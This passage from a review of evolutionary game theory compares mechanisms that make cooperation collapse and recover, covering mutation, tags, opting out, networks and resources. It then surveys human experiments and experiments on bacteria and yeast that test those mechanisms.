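| Quasi-cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC | Chance disturbs a steady mixture | 3 | Mutation, finite population | Roughly regular | Mainly payoffs, with a small effect of mutation | Yes, every swing |
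| Shared resource | Plenty makes defection pay | 2 | A resource that responds to the players | Regular, or slower each round | Speed of strategies and resource | Yes, if scarcity makes cooperation pay |
| Grid with empty sites | Defectors invade growing clusters | 2 | Grid, changing environment | Irregular | How long cooperators take to form tight clusters | Yes |
| Opting out | Defectors exploit large groups | 3 | Loners; a disturbance for each burst if r is at most 2 | Regular if r is above 2 | Payoffs and imitation rule | Yes, through loners |
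| Tags and tolerance | A less tolerant mutant joins the group | Many | Mutation biased towards tolerance | Irregular in simulations, regular in the two-tag model | Speed of the drift towards tolerance | Yes, with a new tag |
| Tags and defectors | Defectors acquire the tag | 2 per tag | Mutation, finite population | Irregular | Mutation rates | Yes, with a new tag |
| Evolving payoffs | Larger benefits bring larger costs | Many | Mutation of payoffs | One collapse | How fast payoffs change | Not necessarily |

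The entries for the shared resource and for opting out with r above 2 describe infinite populations. In a finite population, these cycles would also need mutation or newcomers from elsewhere to bring back lost strategies. This need would arise especially soon when each round of the resource cycle takes three times as long as the one before.

### What happens as mutation becomes rarer

In the neutral model, the time before a collapse grows without limit as mutation becomes rarer, because a uniform population of cooperators has no defectors to copy until a mutant appears. With an influential node, the time does not grow in this way, at least over the range of mutation rates that Kim and colleagues tried. There are always defectors somewhere on the grid, so a collapse needs only the right arrangement of neighbours.

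The period of the quasi-cycle depends only weakly on mutation because all three strategies stay present. The equations for the resource cycle don't include mutation.

In Eriksson and Lindgren's cycle in groups of six, the wait for a collapse also doubles when mutation halves, because mutation slowly erodes the protection against defectors. No strategy ever disappears in that cycle, so this scaling does not prove that a population was uniform.

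The same kind of erosion occurs in the tag model and in TFT populations. When nobody exploits a group, its members lose little by becoming more tolerant, just as ALLC players lose nothing among TFT players. Riolo and colleagues point out this resemblance. In all these cases, a long spell of high cooperation may therefore mean that the next collapse is closer. In the neutral model it does not, because the risk of collapse is the same at every step while everyone cooperates.

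### Which observations would separate the explanations?

Average cooperation distinguishes almost none of these instabilities. A regular rhythm rules out simple random switching, but it could come from a limit cycle, a resource cycle or a cycle with loners. Disturbing the population slightly can help tell these apart, because a limit cycle returns to its old size, while the closed loops of the symmetric resource model and the loner game keep their new size.

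A sudden fall in cooperation followed by a slower recovery is evidence against neutral drift, but an influential node, a network of hubs and a new tag can all produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues noted that their model and the tag model both show unstable cooperation through quite different mechanisms. Knowing who cooperates after the recovery would help distinguish an influential node from a new tag. Many of the same players return to cooperation on the grid with an influential node, while the cooperators after a collapse in the tag model have a different tag.

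Other signs are easy to misread. If fewer players take part before cooperation returns, the missing players may have chosen to stay out as loners, or they may have died, as on the grid with empty sites. If a resource rises and falls shortly after cooperation does, its depletion may be causing the cycle, or cooperators may help maintain the resource while something else makes cooperation collapse.

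Experiments that remove one ingredient would give clearer answers.

| Change | Expected result if that ingredient causes the instability |
|---|---|
| Keep the resource at a constant level | Cooperation stops cycling |
| Make everyone take part | Defection takes over and stays in a well-mixed population |
| Prevent new tags from appearing | Cooperation does not return after defectors acquire the tag |
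| Remove the one-way links | Sudden breakdowns stop |
| Keep benefits and costs fixed | The lasting decline does not occur |
| Make copying independent of payoffs | Collapses continue only if drift causes them |

Kim and colleagues' runs without one-way links are one such test. In another, Hauert and colleagues made participation compulsory on a grid, where players copied more successful neighbours with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. Cooperators then survived only if r was at least about 3.9, compared with just over 2 when players could opt out and loners earned 1.

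Removing one factor may be less informative when several act together. In *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma*, Shuvo and Kabir (2024) combined opting out with a changing environment and found chaos, oscillations and steady coexistence. Chaotic fluctuations are irregular even without chance events, so irregular timing alone would not show that mutation or a small population was responsible.

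Cooperation can take a very long time to recover even when payoffs are fixed, as in the well-mixed donation game, and this would look the same as a lasting collapse caused by evolving payoffs. Measuring b and c before and after the collapse would help distinguish the two, because evolving payoffs cannot be the cause if neither has changed.

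## Have such rises and falls been observed in people or microbes?

A few laboratory experiments have produced repeated rises and falls in cooperation. The clearest human case is a public goods game that students could refuse to join. In bacterial mats, cooperation has been lost and recovered dozens of times, but only because experimenters kept restarting the mats. Other experiments show a single collapse, a gradual decline or swings that die away.

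### How often people try something else

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured how people change their behaviour in a spatial prisoner's dilemma. They divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a virtual four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined. In each of 25 rounds, a student chose one move to use against all four neighbours, then saw the neighbours' moves and payoffs. In each game, two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten.

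To estimate the mutation rate, the researchers looked at players whose four neighbours had all made the same move as them, leaving nobody different to imitate. Cooperators in this position switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. These rates are roughly 2,500 times the rate of 0.0001 used in the neutral model and 25 times a rate of 0.01. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory has focused on low mutation rates.

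The measured rates may overstate random exploration. The figure for cooperators comes from only 45 decisions, compared with 1,400 for defectors. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators may also defect on purpose, because this can earn €1.60 in the next round instead of €1.20. At first, copying the best-paid neighbour could not explain 38 per cent of decisions, but this share fell by about 4 per cent per round, which implies about 15 per cent by the end. A longer experiment might find less exploration, though probably still far more than most models assume.

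The evidence for imitation is weaker than it first appears. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the same data. Players matched their best-paid neighbour's last move about 75 per cent of the time, but that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. Randomly shuffling the neighbourhoods made the match only slightly worse. Players' choices also depended on their own last move. If many neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, while those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate.

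### Which patterns could survive so much exploration?

At a mutation rate of 25 per cent, the neutral model could not keep switching between extremes. The critical rate for 16 players is 1/18, or 5.6 per cent, and at 25 per cent near-even mixtures are the most common in any population of more than two. Hubs also could not hold cooperation at one level for long, because each hub would change its move spontaneously about once every four rounds.

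The trigger for breakdowns caused by an influential node would usually be missing. If cooperators switch to defection 28 per cent of the time, eight cooperating neighbours have only a 7 per cent chance of all cooperating again in the next round, even if none of them copies a defector.

Clusters of cooperators did not survive in the experiment. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined in much the same way with fixed and changing neighbours. Grujić and colleagues simulated the rules they had fitted to the data and found that fixed neighbours made no difference in much larger populations either. Exploration explains why the grid didn't help. The published curves are averages over groups, so they can't show whether cooperation rose and fell within a single group.

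Exploration might still benefit players who punish defectors. Switching between two moves 25 per cent of the time is equivalent to choosing at random half the time, and at that rate only the cooperative mixture remained in the punishment model described earlier. But these students couldn't punish, so the experiment doesn't show how readily people would explore punishment.

### When people can change partners

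In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation failed when people could seldom change their links and lasted when they could change them often. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested whether more frequent changes always help cooperation.

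Researchers recruited 1,529 people online and placed them in 90 networks with an average of 17 players. A cooperator paid 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, so the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 2. In each of 15 rounds, the computer selected a fixed percentage of all pairs and let one member of each pair cut the link between them or create one if there was none. They tested nine percentages from 0 to 100, with ten networks for each.

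About 65 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best when players could make or break links in 70 per cent of pairs each round. At low percentages, people accepted links to defectors because they wanted more partners, and cooperators with many defecting neighbours then began to defect. At 100 per cent, defectors re-attached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them. They could do this because creating a link did not require the other player's consent, and Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that requiring it could have changed the results.

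The peak loosely resembles Cavaliere and colleagues' finding that prosperity is highest when newcomers copy an intermediate share of their role model's links. In that model, however, players inherit their partners instead of choosing them. The experiment supports the broader idea that changes in the network affect whether cooperation lasts. But it shows only different rates of decline, and 15 rounds are too few to tell whether cooperation would return after a collapse.

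### Do people copy an influential defector?

None of these experiments tests the breakdowns that Kim and colleagues predicted. A direct test would give one person a large audience who can see and copy that person but hardly affect his or her payoff. The person would then defect while most others were cooperating.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, came closest to testing this. They had groups of 24 people play a public goods game with their network neighbours, and the shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions. In later runs they added artificial players who either always gave everything or always gave nothing. The real players generally behaved like conditional cooperators, who give more when those around them give more. These runs tested how people respond to a defecting neighbour, but not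 what happens when a fifth of the population is watching the same defector.

Defection can spread between people for reasons other than imitation. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) analysed games in groups of about 20 and found that selfishness remained contagious even when people could change partners. Jordan and colleagues suggest that cooperators were retaliating against defectors. If so, a defector could bring down cooperation without earning more than the cooperators around it. In the model, the influential node spreads defection only when it earns more than they do.

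In a more recent experiment, *How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game* (Xu, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found that introducing leaders did not raise contributions. Letting people volunteer to lead worked worst, mainly because a lack of volunteers signalled that others would not cooperate and because candidates relied on other leaders to contribute. This result bears on whether influence helps cooperation, but a game played only once can't show cooperation breaking down and then recovering.

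### Rotation when people can opt out

In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the predicted rotation among cooperators, defectors and loners. They had 280 students play 57 rounds in 20 groups of 14. In each round, the computer invited six of the 14 to play. An invited student could stay out and receive €1.25, or join and decide whether to pay €1.25 into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among those who had joined. A contributor therefore got back 60 cents for each euro they paid in when six students joined, but €1.20 when three did.

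For the first seven rounds, the screen showed false results in which one of the three choices was the most common. In round eight, the students most often made the predicted choice in each case.

- After apparent defectors, they mostly stayed out.
- After apparent loners, they mostly cooperated.
- After apparent cooperators, they mostly defected.

The screen then displayed true results for 50 rounds. When the most common choice changed between rounds, the change followed the predicted order significantly more often than the reverse.

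This is a recurrent cycle, and it supports opting out as the mechanism. As in the models, averaging across groups hides the cycle. The last 30 rounds had about 32 per cent loners, 30 per cent cooperators and 38 per cent defectors overall, and these shares barely changed between the two halves of that period.

The experiment doesn't show what kind of cycle occurred, because the main test counts the direction of changes and not their size or period. It also doesn't show that the students imitated one another. Imitation made the oscillations last in the simulations by Hauert and colleagues, but in a group of only 14 players, repeated chance disturbances could sustain a rotation without it.

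Longer records of cooperation would help show whether it repeatedly rises and falls. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, 360 students played for 300 rounds in groups of six, but rock-paper-scissors involves no cooperation.

### Bacterial mats that defectors bring down

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* soon uses up the oxygen in unshaken broth. Some mutants produce a glue that holds cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is still oxygen. Making the glue lowers their fitness, which during the first 24 hours of competition was 80 per cent of that of their ancestors, which don't make it. Mutants that stop making glue can defect by staying in the mat and using the oxygen there.

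In 2003, Paul and Katrina Rainey reported that defectors had evolved by day five in ten-day cultures founded by mat-formers. When the researchers mixed the two types from the start, defectors made up 24 per cent of the cells in the mat by day three, and the mat collapsed abruptly after day four. A three-day-old mat without defectors could hold 432 milligrams of glass beads, while one with 24 per cent defectors gave way under 79 milligrams.

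These measurements cover a single collapse, although the Raineys also report that mat-formers re-emerged after each collapse. The mechanism combines mutation with a changing environment. Mats create a place where defectors do well. Defectors use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours new mat-formers.

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) turned this into a repeated cycle. They let a mat grow for six days, moved only its defectors to fresh broth, and three days later used the most common new mat-former to start the next mat. All 120 lines failed by the sixth cycle, mostly because they had not produced enough defectors in time. In a second experiment, successful lines replaced those that failed, and all 15 populations, each of eight lines, still had survivors after ten cycles. In the most successful line, a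 fault in DNA repair had made it easy for mutations to switch one gene on and off.

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports the longest series, in which one population switched between mat-formers and defectors 80 times in 720 days. The mutation rate at one gene rose about 10,000-fold, and the failure rate per change fell from 26 to 10 per cent once mutations of this kind were driving the changes. The models treat the mutation rate μ as fixed, but in this experiment selection raised it where it was most useful.

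In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) continued the line with the genetic switch for ten more cycles. Fewer cultures failed with the switch than without it. Mats were also harder to maintain in wider tubes, where 40 of 96 collapsed too early in the first cycle, compared with 3 of 96 in standard tubes. A press release from the science news service idw describes a 2026 mat experiment by Karita and colleagues in which switching between dispersing and staying put drove the evolutionary sequence.

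The repeated cycles show that mutation can restore cooperation many times. But the experimenters chose which type started each phase, set the timing and replaced the lines that failed, so the cycles don't show that a population left alone would keep cycling.

Cooperation also depends on how many cells start a new mat. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, disturbed cultures every four days and restarted them with between 1,000 and 100 million cells. Defectors were more common when more cells survived the disturbance. This fits the idea that cooperation recovers more easily when a few related cooperators can grow together, as in the network model with copied links.

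### Collapses without a recovery

In other bacterial experiments, cooperation collapsed once. In *Extracellular enzyme production and cheating in Pseudomonas fluorescens depend on diffusion rates* (2014), Allison, Lu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of bacteria that did and did not produce a shared enzyme. After 20 days, the enzyme had disappeared. It declined similarly in cultures that began with only producers, which suggests mutation created defectors there. This supports the first half of the models' cycle, in which defectors arise and exploit cooperators.

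Cooperation can be much harder to recover than to lose. In *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Granato and Kümmerli (2017) started with defectors that produced too little of a shared iron-collecting molecule and grew them in conditions known to favour cooperation. After about 200 generations, none of the 720 clones they tested had returned to full cooperation. In most of the two-strategy models, mutation is equally likely in both directions, but breaking a cooperative trait may be easier than restoring it. Recovery would then take longer than those models predict, even when payoffs favour cooperation.

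A collapse can help cooperators if some of them survive it. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that needed a shared substance to survive a lethal stress. Defectors made the population crash, and the crash could help rescue cooperation. This required both limits on space and a shared substance that was essential for survival. The result supports feedback between cooperation and population size, similar to that in the bursts on a grid with empty sites, but a single rescue does not establish a repeating cycle.

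### Spirals that die away in yeast

In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) measured this kind of feedback in yeast. Cooperating cells make an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars. About 99 per cent of these simpler sugars diffuse away to other cells, including defectors that don't make the enzyme.

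In a dense population there is enough sugar for all the cells, and defectors grow faster because they avoid the burden of making the enzyme. As cooperators become scarce, sugar runs short and the population shrinks. Cooperators then have the advantage, because they keep about 1 per cent of the sugar they produce.

The researchers started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of cooperators, and diluted each one 667-fold every day for five days, or about 50 generations. They followed another 60, which started close to equilibrium, for eight days. Plotted against each other, density and the share of cooperators traced spirals. Populations that started too small died out, even though their share of cooperators was rising. The others approached a steady state with about 58,000 cells per microlitre, of which 8.6 per cent were cooperators.

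This oscillation is damped, so it does not become a lasting cycle. Chance could in principle sustain a quasi-cycle around such a steady state, but with so many cells the swings would probably be too small to detect. The experiment supports environmental feedback as a source of oscillation, and the oscillation does not require new mutants because both types are present from the start.

Defectors reduced the steady population size by less than 10 per cent but made the population much more fragile. When Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures 32,000-fold for one day, all six populations of pure cooperators recovered and all six mixed populations died out. Only one of six mixed populations survived a sudden increase in the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, but all six survived when the same increase came in two steps.
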